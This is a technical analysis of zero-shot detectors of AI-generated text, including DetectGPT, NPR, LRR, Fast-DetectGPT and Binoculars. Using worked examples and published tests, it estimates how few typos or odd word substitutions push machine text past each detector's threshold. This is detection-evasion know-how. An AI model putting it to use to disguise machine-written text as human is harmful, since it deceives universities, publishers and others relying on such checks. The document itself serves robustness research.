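Mitchell and colleagues reported that DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 on news text across five generators, compared with 0.87 for log-rank. On text from the largest generator, GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached 0.95, while the best simple score reached 0.81.

Su and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven generators, each scoring its own text, and 50 copies per text. They also tested two scores of their own, LRR and NPR. LRR divides a text's log-likelihood by its log-rank, ignoring the sign, and needs no copies. NPR compares the log-rank of the copies with that of the original.

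| Score | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Log-rank | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| LRR | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| DetectGPT | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| NPR | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

DetectGPT has a large advantage on news, a modest one on Wikipedia passages and none on stories. The advantage also depends on which model generated the text. On Wikipedia passages from Llama-13B, DetectGPT scored 0.47 and NPR 0.49, no better than guessing, while LRR scored 0.69.

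Which score works better also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, DetectGPT averaged 0.89 and the log-likelihood score 0.81, but at 0.5 DetectGPT averaged 0.86 and the log-likelihood score 0.99. When a generator mostly picks its most probable words, the average log-likelihood alone detects unedited text very well, and the altered copies add computation without improving accuracy.

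A detector that uses $K$ altered copies needs $K t_p+(K+1)t_m$ seconds per text, where $t_p$ is the time for one refill and $t_m$ is the time to score one text. With the timings that Su and colleagues give for T5-3B and GPT-2 XL, a detector with 50 copies takes about 8 seconds per text, compared with 0.06 seconds for the log-likelihood score.

Using fewer copies saves time but weakens the detector. With ten copies on unedited news text, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 for the plain difference and 0.85 for the normalised one, both slightly below log-rank. At a 5% false positive rate, the two versions caught 22% and 31% of machine texts, against 50% for log-rank. With a single copy, the AUROC was 0.69. Weak refills may also have lowered these results, since the paper names T5-small as the refill model in one place and the larger T5-3B in another. DetectGPT set up this way is less accurate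 than log-rank on unedited text, so it must lose less accuracy under edits to match it.

### Why most of an edit cancels

The earlier 120-token text, with each word counted as one token, has an average log probability of −2.0 per token. If its altered copies average −2.2, the difference is 0.2 per token, or 24 in total log probability. Totals are easier to follow here because the effect of an edit is also a total. If human texts average a difference of zero, the threshold halfway between 0 and 24 is 12. These numbers are invented, as is the drop of 13 per edit.

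Someone now changes one word, and the original's total falls by 13. The detector makes its copies from the edited text, so the bad word is in them as well unless T5 happens to replace it. With 15% of words masked, the bad word survives in about 85% of copies, and each of those also loses 13. In the other 15%, T5 puts a more ordinary word in its place, and the copy scores roughly as it would have without the edit. The copies' average therefore falls by 0.85 × 13, or 11.05. If $c$ is the cost of the edit and $m$ the share of words masked, the difference changes by

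$$-c+(1-m)\,c=-m\,c,$$

which is −1.95 here. Each edit removes about 2 from the starting 24. Six edits leave 12.3 and the seventh leaves 10.35, below the threshold, whereas the plain log-likelihood score crosses its own threshold at the third edit. After the thirteenth the difference is slightly negative, and the machine text scores as more human than the average human text.

When a text is at a local peak in probability, an edit that introduces an unlikely word lowers its probability. Most rewordings leave that word alone and lower the probability further. A rewording that removes it raises the probability sharply, and a few of those are enough to shrink the average drop. The refills no longer behave like steps in random directions, because almost any replacement for the unlikely word raises the probability.

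The 85% survival rate looks like the source of the protection, which suggests that masking fewer words would give more of it. It wouldn't. Let $\delta$ be the average amount that refilling one word takes off an unedited machine text's total. Masking 18 words lowers the total by 24, so $\delta$ is about 1.33, and the starting difference is $m n\delta$. The number of edits needed to cross a halfway threshold is then

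$$k\approx\frac{m n\delta/2}{m\,c}=\frac{n\,\delta}{2c},$$

and the masking rate has dropped out. With 5% of words masked, each edit would remove only 0.65, but the starting difference would be 8 and the threshold 4, so the seventh edit would still cross it. Fewer masked words would also mean that each copy carries less information about the text.

The plain score withstands $n g/c$ edits, where $g$ is the distance to the threshold per token, so DetectGPT withstands more when $\delta/2$ is greater than $g$. In the example, $\delta/2$ is 0.67 and $g$ is 0.25, so DetectGPT withstands 2.7 times as many edits. If refilling a word lowered the log-probability of an unedited machine text by less than 0.5 on average, DetectGPT would fail sooner than the plain score, despite the cancellation. A detector's builder can measure $\delta$ and $g$ on unedited texts before deciding whether the copies are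 worth the extra computation.

Length has the same effect as before. In a text of 1,200 tokens, the starting difference would be about 240, and it would take 62 edits to cross the threshold, compared with 24 for the plain score. That is about 5% of the text, up from about 2%.

The subtraction also doesn't limit the harm a single word can do. It multiplies that harm by 0.15, so the result can still grow without limit. The harm from one word would have to reach 80 to cross the threshold alone, far more than the edits in these examples cause, but the harm from several moderately bad words adds up.

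### What dividing by the spread does

The normalised version has a second problem: edits make the copies' scores more varied. Before any edit, the copies differ only in which ordinary words T5 replaced and with what. After an edit, some copies contain the bad word and some don't, and the two groups' totals are 13 apart. Each edit adds about $m(1-m)c^2 = 0.15 \times 0.85 \times 169 \approx 21.5$ to the variance of the copies' totals.

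Suppose the copies' totals start with a standard deviation of 8, a variance of 64. The normalised score starts at 24/8, or 3, and the halfway threshold is 1.5. After $k$ edits it is

$$z_k=\frac{24-1.95k}{\sqrt{64+21.5k}}.$$

One edit lowers the numerator by 8% and raises the denominator by 16%, so at first the change in the denominator reduces the score more. The score falls to 1.60 after three edits and 1.32 after four. It drops below the threshold at the fourth edit, compared with the seventh for the plain difference.

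Normalising still helps with texts whose copies vary widely in score for reasons unrelated to authorship. Dividing by the spread stops those texts from dominating the ranking, which may be why it helped slightly on the unedited news text. Real tests also show its disadvantage under editing. Across the character edits in their stress test, Wang and colleagues found that the normalised version kept 56% of its unedited AUROC, while the plain difference kept 63%.

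A wider spread also makes the copies' mean total less certain. With ten copies, its standard error is 2.5 before editing and 4.4 after six edits, when the text is only 0.3 from the threshold. The verdict then depends largely on which words the detector happened to mask. Keeping the original precision would take about three times as many copies.

### NPR, a ratio of log-ranks

NPR, short for normalised perturbed log-rank, makes the same comparison with ranks and divides where DetectGPT subtracts. If $R$ is a text's average log-rank,

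$$\text{NPR}(x)=\frac{\frac1K\sum_k R(\tilde x_k)}{R(x)}.$$

Refilling words usually raises the log-rank. Su and colleagues expected it to rise more for machine text, so a high ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Using T5-3B, NPR reached an average AUROC of 0.91 with ten copies, while DetectGPT needed 50 to match it.

An edit affects NPR in much the same way as the normalised difference. Say the 120-token machine text has a total log-rank of 96 and its copies average 115.2, a ratio of 1.20. Human texts have a ratio of 1.00, so the halfway threshold is 1.10. An edit that moves one token from rank 1 to about rank 20,000 adds 10 to the original's total, leaving follow-on effects aside, and 8.5 to the copies' average. After $k$ edits,

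$$\text{NPR}_k=1+\frac{19.2-1.5k}{96+10k}.$$

The numerator shrinks as before, but now the denominator, the original's log-rank, also grows. The fourth edit brings the ratio to 1.097, just under the threshold. If human texts had an average total of 144, plain log-rank would cross its halfway point at the third edit, so the copies help NPR very little.

The table puts the four scores side by side, with each threshold in the heading.

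| Edits | Log-likelihood (−2.25) | Plain difference (12) | Normalised difference (1.5) | NPR (1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 24.00 | 3.00 | 1.200 |
| 1 | −2.11 | 22.05 | 2.38 | 1.167 |
| 3 | −2.33 | 18.15 | 1.60 | 1.117 |
| 4 | −2.43 | 16.20 | 1.32 | 1.097 |
| 7 | −2.76 | 10.35 | 0.71 | 1.052 |
| 13 | −3.41 | −1.35 | −0.07 | 0.999 |

NPR is most fragile on highly predictable text. If the original's total log-rank were 48 and its copies' 57.6, the ratio would still start at 1.20, but it would cross the threshold by the second of the same edits. Log-rank is still capped, so a single unlikely token can add only about 12 to the total.

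### Copies that keep every word

A local edit affects DetectGPT's score through the copies that lose the edited word. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) uses a copy that keeps every word. The detector shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is a single sentence, and a small open model, GPT-Neo, computes the text's perplexity before and after. It needs only one shuffled copy and no second model to write refills. La Cava and Tagarelli argue that a generator picks one token at a time without an overall plan, so shuffling disrupts its text differently from a person's. In their data, the perplexities of machine texts were more tightly clustered than those of human texts before shuffling and more scattered afterwards.

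After a sentence shuffle, a misspelled word still follows the same words in its own sentence, so it should add almost as much surprisal to the copy as to the original. Whether this increase cancels out depends on how the detector compares the two perplexities. Suppose they are 7.39 for the original and 9.00 for the shuffled copy. Five edits that each add 13 nats multiply both by 1.72, giving 12.70 and 15.47. Their ratio stays at 1.22, but their difference grows from 1.61 to 2.77 and their sum from 16.4 to 28.2.

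La Cava and Tagarelli use five such measures and combine them by majority vote. The ratio, its logarithm and the percentage change stay the same when an edit changes both versions' scores by the same factor, but the sum and the difference do not. The three stable measures can form a majority if the detector keeps all five, but it drops any measure whose values don't fit a standard statistical distribution for that kind of text.

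La Cava and Tagarelli tested the detector against 11 kinds of attack, including character and word substitutions, and report state-of-the-art performance. The method needs labelled human and machine texts from each domain to fit those distributions, so it is not strictly zero-shot, although they describe it that way.

### What the derivation leaves out

The calculation for DetectGPT underestimates the follow-on effects of an edit, because it assumes that a copy which keeps the edited word also keeps the full drop in the probability of later words. T5 may replace one of those later words with something that suits the new context better, which removes part of the drop from the copy. A later word's drop appears in a copy only if both the edit and that word survive, which happens in roughly 72% to 78% of copies. If the replacement words never had this drop, each edit would lower the score by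 up to 2.3 instead of 1.95, and the score would cross the threshold at the sixth edit instead of the seventh.

Poor refills have the opposite effect. T5 also reads the edited text, and a garbled word gives it less useful context, so its suggestions nearby may be odd. An odd refill lowers the copy's score and so increases the difference, which makes the text look more machine-like. This would slow the failure of the plain difference a little. The effect on the normalised version is mixed, because erratic refills also widen the spread. Mitchell and colleagues' test on partly rewritten text doesn't show how large this effect is, since T5 itself did the rewriting and presumably left few garbled words.

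An edit's effect also depends on its position. The published code never masks the last word of a text, so an edit there cancels out completely, while edits elsewhere affect the score by slightly different amounts. Two edits in neighbouring words often disappear in the same copies, which widens the spread among the copies more than two distant edits would. The combined effect of several edits may differ from the sum of their separate effects, for the same reasons as in the plain score.

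The largest uncertainty in the example is the starting difference of 24 between the machine and human scores. Wang and colleagues found that DetectGPT lost less accuracy than log-rank under editing, as the derivation predicts, but that two to six character edits could still take it below chance. In the example, that takes about 13 edits. If each of their edits lowered the score as much as an edit does in the example, their machine texts would have started only 4 to 12 above the human ones. Their patch leaves the least probable tokens out of the masking and the score, and is meant to reduce the part of the drop that doesn't cancel between the text and its altered copies.

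Tang and colleagues propose a more recent comparison score that is also vulnerable. Their method alters the context and compares the scoring model's two predictions for each token. It takes 0.18 seconds per text, far less than making 50 copies. When they deleted characters from English machine texts and left the human texts unchanged, the share of machine texts detected at a 5% false positive rate fell from 65.6% to 21.4%.

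## Scores that compare the text with the model's expectations

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) drops the altered copies that make DetectGPT slow. At each position, it compares the log probability of the actual token with the average log probability of the tokens the model might have produced there. This score is much faster to compute and better at separating human from AI text when neither has been edited, but it loses most of the cancellation that protects DetectGPT from a misspelled word. Binoculars, which divides by an expected value instead of subtracting it, has the same weakness.

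### Fast-DetectGPT

The method uses a sampling model $q$, which supplies the alternatives, and a scoring model $p$, which can be the same model. At position $j$, the alternatives have an average log probability $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$:

$$\mu_j=\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<j})\log p(v\mid x_{<j}),\qquad \sigma_j^2=\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<j})\log^2 p(v\mid x_{<j})-\mu_j^2.$$

The score adds up the differences and divides by the overall spread, and a high value suggests a machine:

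$$d(x)=\frac{\sum_j\big(\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})-\mu_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}}.$$

Every prediction is conditioned on the given text, not on the alternatives, so one pass of each model is enough. By default the code draws 10,000 samples per position, but summing over the whole vocabulary gives exact values with almost identical accuracy and is a further 10% faster.

The last position of the soup sentence, for example, has four possible continuations. The average log probability there is −1.21, and the standard deviation is 0.57. "Eat", at −0.69, is 0.52 above the average. "Serve", at −2.08, would be 0.87 below it.

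When the same model is used for both roles, $\mu_j$ is minus the entropy, and the numerator is the total log probability plus the total entropy. For the soup sentence that is −12.71 + 19.6 ≈ 6.9, or about 1.15 per token. *When Less is More* (2026) reverses the sign of this quantity, doesn't divide it by the spread, and calls it the Entropy Gap Score. Dividing by the spread raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC by only 0.002, compared with 0.017 for DetectGPT. Wang, Rushing and colleagues also found the effect of the division negligible in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026).

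In Bao and colleagues' timing test, DetectGPT with 100 copies took 79,113 seconds (about 22 hours). Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds, making it 340 times faster. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.989, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT, when each of five generators scored its own text. It still reached 0.968 when GPT-J supplied the alternatives and GPT-Neo did the scoring, while DetectGPT fell to 0.874 with GPT-Neo as its scoring model. On GPT-4's text, Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.906 and DetectGPT reached 0.623.

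The calculation needs the whole predicted distribution, but commercial services usually return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the rest of the distribution from those few. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, it averaged an AUROC of about 0.95 on text from five commercial models of the time.

### What adding the entropy does

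Token log probabilities vary widely for reasons unrelated to authorship, as in the example of "soup" after "The". Adding the entropy corrects for this, because entropy is high wherever many words could come next. On news text from ChatGPT, Bao and colleagues measured an average standard deviation of 2.19 for the token log probabilities and 1.63 after adding the entropy.

If a model samples from its full distribution, the expected log probability of each token is minus the entropy, so the numerator should average zero. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) turns this into a formal test that attributes a text to a model when the text's average surprise (the negative of the log-likelihood score) is within a chosen tolerance of the average entropy. The chance of missing the model's own text provably falls exponentially with length, although halving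 the tolerance requires about four times as much text for the same guarantee. The proof covers unedited model output, and the paper leaves guarantees for edited text to future work.

The observed scores are higher than this theory suggests. Bao and colleagues report values around 3 for machine text and around 0 for human text. This is probably because many generators select probable tokens more often than plain sampling would, and because using a separate sampling model adds the divergence between the two models to the expected surprise. The shift doesn't matter for detection, which only requires a gap between the two groups.

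### Why the direct effect does not cancel

The expected value $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ depend only on the tokens before position $j$, so replacing the token at $j$ lowers its log probability without changing either of them. In the soup sentence, changing "hot" to "loud" lowers the log probability from −1.39 to −10.82, while the entropy stays at 2.6. The difference between the log probability and its expected value falls from 1.21 to −8.22, a drop of 9.43, the same as in the plain log-likelihood score.

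In DetectGPT's formula, an edit that directly lowers the text's log-probability by $c$ lowers the difference by $mc$, where $m$ is the share of words that T5 replaces. Fast-DetectGPT draws a fresh alternative at every position, so none of the alternatives keeps the edited word. This corresponds to $m=1$, so the edit's direct effect lowers the difference by the full $c$.

An edit's effects on later tokens partly cancel in these scores. A misplaced word makes the next tokens less probable, but it usually also makes the model less certain about them, which raises the entropy. In "The soup was too loud to eat", the misplaced "loud" lowers the log probability of "eat" by 1.20. If it also raises the entropy there from 1.2 to 2.1 (an invented figure), the score falls by only 0.30.

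The standard deviations on ChatGPT's news text allow a rough guess at the size of this offset. Entropy had a standard deviation of 1.61, which, together with the other two figures, implies that entropy is on average about 0.5 higher at positions where the token's log probability is lower by 1. If edited contexts behave the same way, about half of the follow-on effect cancels. This is an extrapolation, because the 0.5 comes from comparing different positions in unedited text, not the same position before and after an edit.

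The offset can also fail when a later token that was already improbable becomes even less probable. According to a proposition by Guo and colleagues, the token's log probability can then fall without limit while the change in Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy, stays small.

An unlikely word can even make the model more certain about the next one. In an illustration by Radvand and colleagues, a model given "The sun is" spreads its prediction over "shining", "bright" and "hot". Given "The sun also", it assigns "rises" a probability of 0.88 because of Hemingway's title. If all the unlisted words are treated as one outcome, the entropy falls from 1.24 to 0.53. Changing "The sun is bright" to "The sun also bright" lowers the log probability of "bright" by at least 2.3. The Fast-DetectGPT numerator falls by at least 3.0 at that word, so adding the entropy makes the follow-on effect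 worse here.

### Counting edits

In the 120-token example, the log probability per token averages −2.0 for machine text and −2.5 for human text. Suppose the entropy averages 2.0 for both. The numerator is then 0 for machine text and −60 for human text, and the threshold halfway between them is −30. Each edit has a direct effect of 10 and a follow-on effect of 3. Half of the follow-on effect cancels, so each edit lowers the numerator by 11.5. The third edit brings the machine text to −34.5, which is below the threshold. The log-likelihood score also fails at the third edit.

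The two scores differ more at a strict threshold, because Fast-DetectGPT's scores vary less from text to text. At a 5% false positive rate, one edit defeated the log-likelihood score. Adding the entropy reduces the token-level standard deviation. If it reduces the per-text standard deviation of 0.25 in the same proportion, to about 0.19, the average machine text stays just above Fast-DetectGPT's threshold after two edits and falls below it after the third. Fast-DetectGPT may therefore hold up better in practice, even though each edit does almost as much harm.

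Misspellings that split into several tokens should do less harm than this. Only the first piece's expected value depends solely on unedited text. Later pieces follow a strange fragment, so the entropy at their positions is high. Take the earlier misspelling of "development", whose pieces have log probabilities of −7.0, −3.5 and −4.0, and suppose the entropies at those positions are 2.0, 3.5 and 3.0. The differences are −5.0, 0 and −1.0, a total of −6.0, compared with +0.5 for the correct word. The misspelling therefore lowers the numerator by 6.5, whereas it lowered the log-likelihood score by the equivalent of 9. An odd but correctly spelled word that remains a single token has no later pieces where high entropy could offset low probability.

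The gap on unedited text also matters, and it is shrinking. Wang, Rushing and colleagues had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct either continue human openings or write from the same openings with an instruction added. With the instruction, the expected surprise of the machine texts fell while their actual surprise hardly changed, so their scores moved towards those of human texts. The two scoring models' predictions became more alike on some datasets and more certain on others. In the 120-token example, a fall of 0.1 per token in the expected surprise would take 12 off the numerator, about as much as one edit. Most people use these models by giving them instructions, so the text they get starts closer to the threshold.

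### Binoculars

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, divide instead of subtracting. Their score is the logarithm of the text's perplexity over the logarithm of its "cross-perplexity", which is the surprise that one model would assign, on average, to another model's predictions:

$$B(x)=\frac{-\sum_j\log p_2(x_j\mid x_{<j})}{-\sum_j\sum_v p_1(v\mid x_{<j})\log p_2(v\mid x_{<j})}.$$

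By default, $p_1$ is Falcon-7B and $p_2$ is Falcon-7B-Instruct, the same model tuned to follow instructions. Human texts score about 1 on average, and the detector classifies a text as machine-written if it scores below 0.901. It caught over 90% of unedited ChatGPT passages at a false positive rate of 0.01%. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) points out that Fast-DetectGPT with two models uses the same quantities, apart from its division by the spread.

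The denominator adjusts for unusual prompts. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. Under Falcon, the answer had a log perplexity of 2.20, higher than average human text, so a detector using perplexity alone would have classified it as human. But the model's predictions were also uncertain, which raised the denominator and brought the score to 0.73, well inside the machine range.

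An edit adds its whole direct effect to the numerator and nothing to the denominator, because the predictions at that position were made before the edited token. In the 120-token example, let a machine text have a total surprise of 240 and an expected surprise of 300, a score of 0.80. After $k$ edits,

$$B_k=\frac{240+13k}{300+1.5k}.$$

The score is 0.88 after two edits and 0.92 after three, so it too crosses its threshold at the third. A more predictable text crosses it after fewer edits. If both totals were half as large, the score would still start at 0.80 but would reach 0.95 at the second edit. The capybara passage should need six of the same edits to cross the threshold, because it has 100 words, or perhaps 120 tokens, and its score of 0.73 implies an expected surprise of about 3.0 per token.

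Hans and colleagues also scored strings of random tokens, which averaged about 1.35. Random tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands must have an average surprise of at least 10, so the expected surprise in the denominator must have exceeded 7, far above its level in ordinary prose. When every token is wrong, the predictions become very uncertain, and the higher expected surprise offsets much of the rise in actual surprise. One wrong word in a fluent sentence doesn't raise the expected surprise at its own position.

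They also tested the detector on essays by non-native speakers of English. It classified 99.67% correctly both before and after someone corrected the grammar, and the distribution of scores hardly moved. The test shows that learners' mistakes don't cause false accusations, but it provides little evidence about machine text with mistakes in it, because all the essays were human-written and errors could only push them further from the threshold. Hans and colleagues offer no guarantee against people who try to avoid detection.

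### LRR, where both parts move

A higher LRR, the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank, suggests that a machine wrote the text. Su and colleagues describe the log probability as the model's absolute confidence in a token and the log-rank as its relative confidence. An unlikely word increases the magnitude of both, so one might expect the ratio to stay the same.

An edit leaves LRR unchanged only if it raises total surprise and total log-rank in the proportion they already have. In the 120-token example, the machine text has a total surprise of 240 and a total log-rank of 96, a ratio of 2.50. The human text has totals of 300 and 144, a ratio of 2.08, so the threshold halfway between them is 2.29. An edit that moves a token from rank 1 to rank 20,000 adds about 10 to each total, ignoring follow-on effects. The machine text's ratio falls to 2.36 after one edit and 2.24 after two. LRR therefore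 misclassifies the machine text as human one edit sooner than the log-likelihood score does, even though both totals in the ratio move in the same direction.

LRR holds up better under milder edits. Suppose a synonym lowers a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.001 and its rank from 1 to 50. That adds 5.7 to the surprise and 3.9 to the log-rank, a ratio closer to that of the original text. LRR then crosses its threshold at the seventh edit and the log-likelihood score at the sixth. LRR should therefore be fragile to nonsense words and garbled spellings, but no more fragile to plausible substitutions than log-likelihood or log-rank alone.

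LRR's accuracy on unedited text also depends on which model generated it. In Bao and colleagues' tests, LRR scored higher than log-likelihood on text from five older models (0.93 versus 0.87), but lower on text from ChatGPT (0.85 versus 0.94) and GPT-4 (0.71 versus 0.82).

### Entropy alone

An edit affects entropy only through the predictions that follow it, because entropy doesn't depend on which token appears at the edited position. If each edit raises the total entropy by 1.5, and human texts have 0.2 more entropy per token than machine texts, then eight edits move a 120-token machine text halfway to the human level.

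That assumes low entropy is the sign of a machine. If a detector treats high entropy as the sign, the same edits make machine text look more like machine text. The right direction seems to depend on the generator, which may explain why researchers disagree about it. When Bao and colleagues treated high entropy as the sign, they got an average AUROC of 0.50 on five older models, no better than guessing, but 0.27 on ChatGPT and 0.38 on GPT-4. Reversing the rule changes the last two to 0.73 and 0.62. Although entropy resists edits, it is a weak detector even on unedited text.

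Wang, Rushing and colleagues get more information from entropy with RelPPR, a score that measures how far entropy's peaks stand out from the valleys around them, relative to the text's average entropy. Machine text written to an instruction had the sharpest peaks, and human text had the mildest. An edit doesn't directly affect this score either. It could create a new peak just after the edited words, which would make the text look more machine-written, but the peak would also raise the average entropy, so the net change is hard to predict.

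### What "perturbation-based" hides

Papers group these detectors in ways that obscure how they fail. Su and colleagues accurately call DetectGPT and NPR "perturbation based", since both score altered copies of the text. Radvand and colleagues say Fast-DetectGPT relies on "perturbed versions of the text", although it never makes any. Wang, Rushing and colleagues put DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars in a single family of "dual-model" detectors, but one bad word lowers DetectGPT's difference by about 2 and Fast-DetectGPT's by 11.5. When judging a detector's robustness, it helps to know whether what it compares the text with still contains the edited word.

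The table ranks the scores by how many edits it takes to move an average machine text past a halfway threshold in the 120-token example. The gaps between human and machine text are invented, so differences of one edit mean little. The ranking also assumes that the edits use very improbable words and that T5 produces good refills. At least one real test gave a different order. When Bao and colleagues swapped neighbouring words, DetectGPT's performance fell more than Fast-DetectGPT's.

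| Score | Direct effect | Follow-on effects | Edit that crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Full, and very large | Full | 1st, if the gap is under 330 ranks |
| LRR | Raises both parts, out of proportion | Raise both parts | 2nd |
| Log-likelihood, perplexity | Full, no limit | Full | 3rd |
| Log-rank | Full, capped at about 12 | Full | 3rd |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Full, no limit | About half cancels | 3rd |
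| Binoculars | Full, no limit | About half cancels | 3rd |
| NPR | Mostly cancels, but the divisor grows | Mostly cancel | 4th |
| DetectGPT, normalised | Mostly cancels, but the spread grows | Mostly cancel | 4th |
| Share of words outside the top 100 | At most one word | Only if a word leaves the top 100 | 4th to 9th |
| DetectGPT, plain difference | About 85% cancels | Mostly cancel | 7th |
| Entropy (low = machine) | None | Usually raise it | 8th |
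| Average probability | At most 1/*n* | Small | 11th |
| Luminol-AIDetect's perplexity ratio | Cancels | Mostly cancel | None |

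## Testing a detector and reading the results

The ranking of detectors by fragility so far rests on invented numbers, and published tests conflict on one of its main predictions. DetectGPT withstands more editing than the simple scores in one test but ends well below log-likelihood and log-rank in another. Much of the conflict comes from choices every tester has to make: which texts and scoring model to use, what edits to make and how many, whether to edit the human texts too, and how to measure the result.

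### Choosing the texts and the scoring model

A test needs human texts written without help from a language model. *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,800 texts each from scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews, all published before ChatGPT. Four chat models wrote counterparts from a title, a summary, a story prompt or a first sentence. Wang and colleagues used only news. In their main experiments, GPT-J continued the first 20 tokens of human articles, and the test set held 500 human and 500 machine texts averaging 110 tokens. The machine texts printed in their paper include the human opening, so nearly a fifth of an average machine text may be human writing.

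Sampling settings also affect how hard the test is. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-J's temperature to 1.5 to stop it repeating itself. A high temperature flattens the model's predicted probabilities, so the text contains more improbable tokens and is probably closer to human writing before any edits. Fewer edits are then enough to make a detector mistake it for human writing.

The scoring model matters even more. In the main experiments GPT-J scored its own text, which is the most favourable case for a zero-shot detector. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so Wang and colleagues tried twelve open models as substitutes for scoring its texts and kept the best, GPT-2 Small. Before any editing, log-rank reached an AUROC of only 0.66 on those texts, and the three versions of DetectGPT reached between 0.51 and 0.60. Results from a generator that scores itself are therefore of little use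 to a university or a publisher, because neither knows which model wrote the text it is checking. DetectRL is closer to that situation because it uses GPT-Neo-2.7B to score text from all four chat models.

Averages over generators can also mislead. On DetectRL's mixture of altered and unaltered texts, Binoculars reached 0.97 for Llama 2 and 0.55 for Claude.

### Choosing the edits and the budget

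Wang and colleagues assumed that whoever edits the text knows nothing about the detector. They added typing errors in the proportions that an earlier study had found in keystroke logs: 56% wrong letters, 23% missing letters, 20% extra letters and 1% swapped letters, with at most one error per word. Separate tests used look-alike letters and invisible formatting characters.

Wang and colleagues set their edit budget by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. This is easy to compute but doesn't treat all edits alike. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two changes, and an invisible space also counted as two in their measurements because of how computers store it. Two tests with the same budget may therefore have altered different numbers of words, and the damage depends more on the number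 of altered words than on the distance. Character counts are even less informative when the edits replace whole words, so for those edits they measured how much the text's meaning had changed.

Wu and colleagues used automatic tools designed to fool text classifiers. The tools misspelled words (character-level edits, in the paper's terms), replaced them with near-synonyms (word-level), or did both (sentence-level). The text and a table of settings differ on which tool made which edits, but the printed samples match the text. Since such tools look for vulnerable words, their edits may reduce a detector's accuracy more than random typing errors would. In one printed sample of 45 words, the character-level and word-level tools each changed three words, or about 7%.

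DetectRL gives one result for each kind of edit. A curve over several edit budgets is more useful, because it shows where a detector starts to fail as well as how it performs at the largest budget. The curve should include very small budgets, because changing about 2% of the tokens in the 120-token example was enough to move the score across a halfway threshold.

### Typing errors in Wang and colleagues' test

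Wang and colleagues' results fit that prediction well. They found that about two to six typing errors or look-alike letters per text made most of the detectors worse than chance. These edits change at most about 1% of the characters, but each one falls in a different word, so together they affect roughly 2% to 5% of the tokens. In the example, the score reached the human average, where AUROC is about 0.5, when edits affected 4% of the tokens.

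With more edits, the AUROC of the simplest scores fell almost to 0. Wang and colleagues report relative AUROC, which is the AUROC after editing divided by the AUROC before. Multiplying it by the AUROC before editing gives the AUROC after editing. The table shows these converted values for the average over all their editing tests and for texts with about 18 mixed typing errors.

| Score | Unedited | All editing tests: relative | All editing tests: AUROC | 18 typing errors: relative | 18 typing errors: AUROC |
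|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.68 | 36% | 0.25 | 7% | 0.05 |
| Average probability ("GLTR") | 0.84 | 39% | 0.33 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 42% | 0.36 | 3% | 0.02 |
| DetectGPT, ten copies, normalised | 0.85 | 56% | 0.48 | 15% | 0.13 |
| DetectGPT, ten copies, plain | 0.83 | 63% | 0.52 | 18% | 0.15 |
| DetectGPT, one copy | 0.69 | 75% | 0.51 | 45% | 0.31 |

After the edits, the plain versions of DetectGPT with one copy and with ten both have an AUROC of about 0.5. The one-copy version looks clearly more robust by relative AUROC because it was less accurate before the edits and so had less accuracy to lose.

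An average of 0.5 over many budgets also doesn't mean the detector was guessing throughout. It had some accuracy at small budgets and ranked the texts in reverse at large ones, and these results partly cancel in the average. Testing more large budgets would have lowered the average without any change in the detector.

Relative AUROC has a deeper problem: it measures from 0, although random guessing scores 0.5. A detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 before and after editing, so its relative AUROC would be 100%. It would come first on Wang and colleagues' robustness leaderboard, which averages relative AUROC over editing, paraphrasing and altered prompting and generation. Watermarking leads that leaderboard with 99%. DetectGPT gets 80% with one copy, 69% with ten and 63% with ten and normalisation, and the three simple scores get 48% or 49%. Wang and colleagues do advise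 readers to look at the unedited performance as well.

### How much of DetectGPT's robustness is noise

Wang and colleagues call it counterintuitive that DetectGPT holds up better with fewer copies. Noise can explain this, because a score from a single random copy is noisier than an average over ten, and noise pulls AUROC towards 0.5 from either side. The extra noise therefore lowers AUROC before editing but raises it once the edits have reversed the order of the human and AI texts.

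The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that human and machine scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap between the averages}}{\sqrt2\times\text{spread}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Inverting it gives a number proportional to the gap, measured in units of the spread. Before editing, that number is 0.96 with ten copies and 0.49 with one. The average gap doesn't depend on the number of copies, so using only one must have roughly doubled the spread.

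After 18 typing errors, the number for ten copies is −1.04. If the one-copy version differs only in having more noise, its number should be about half that, −0.53, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.30. The measured AUROC is 0.31. In another typing-error test, ten copies gave an AUROC of 0.33, which predicts 0.41 for one copy, and the measured value was 0.43. So noise accounts for nearly all of the one-copy version's apparent advantage.

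DetectGPT's advantage over log-rank is partly real. To compare scores with different amounts of noise, define the share of the gap lost as

$$G=1-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC after editing})}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC before editing})}.$$

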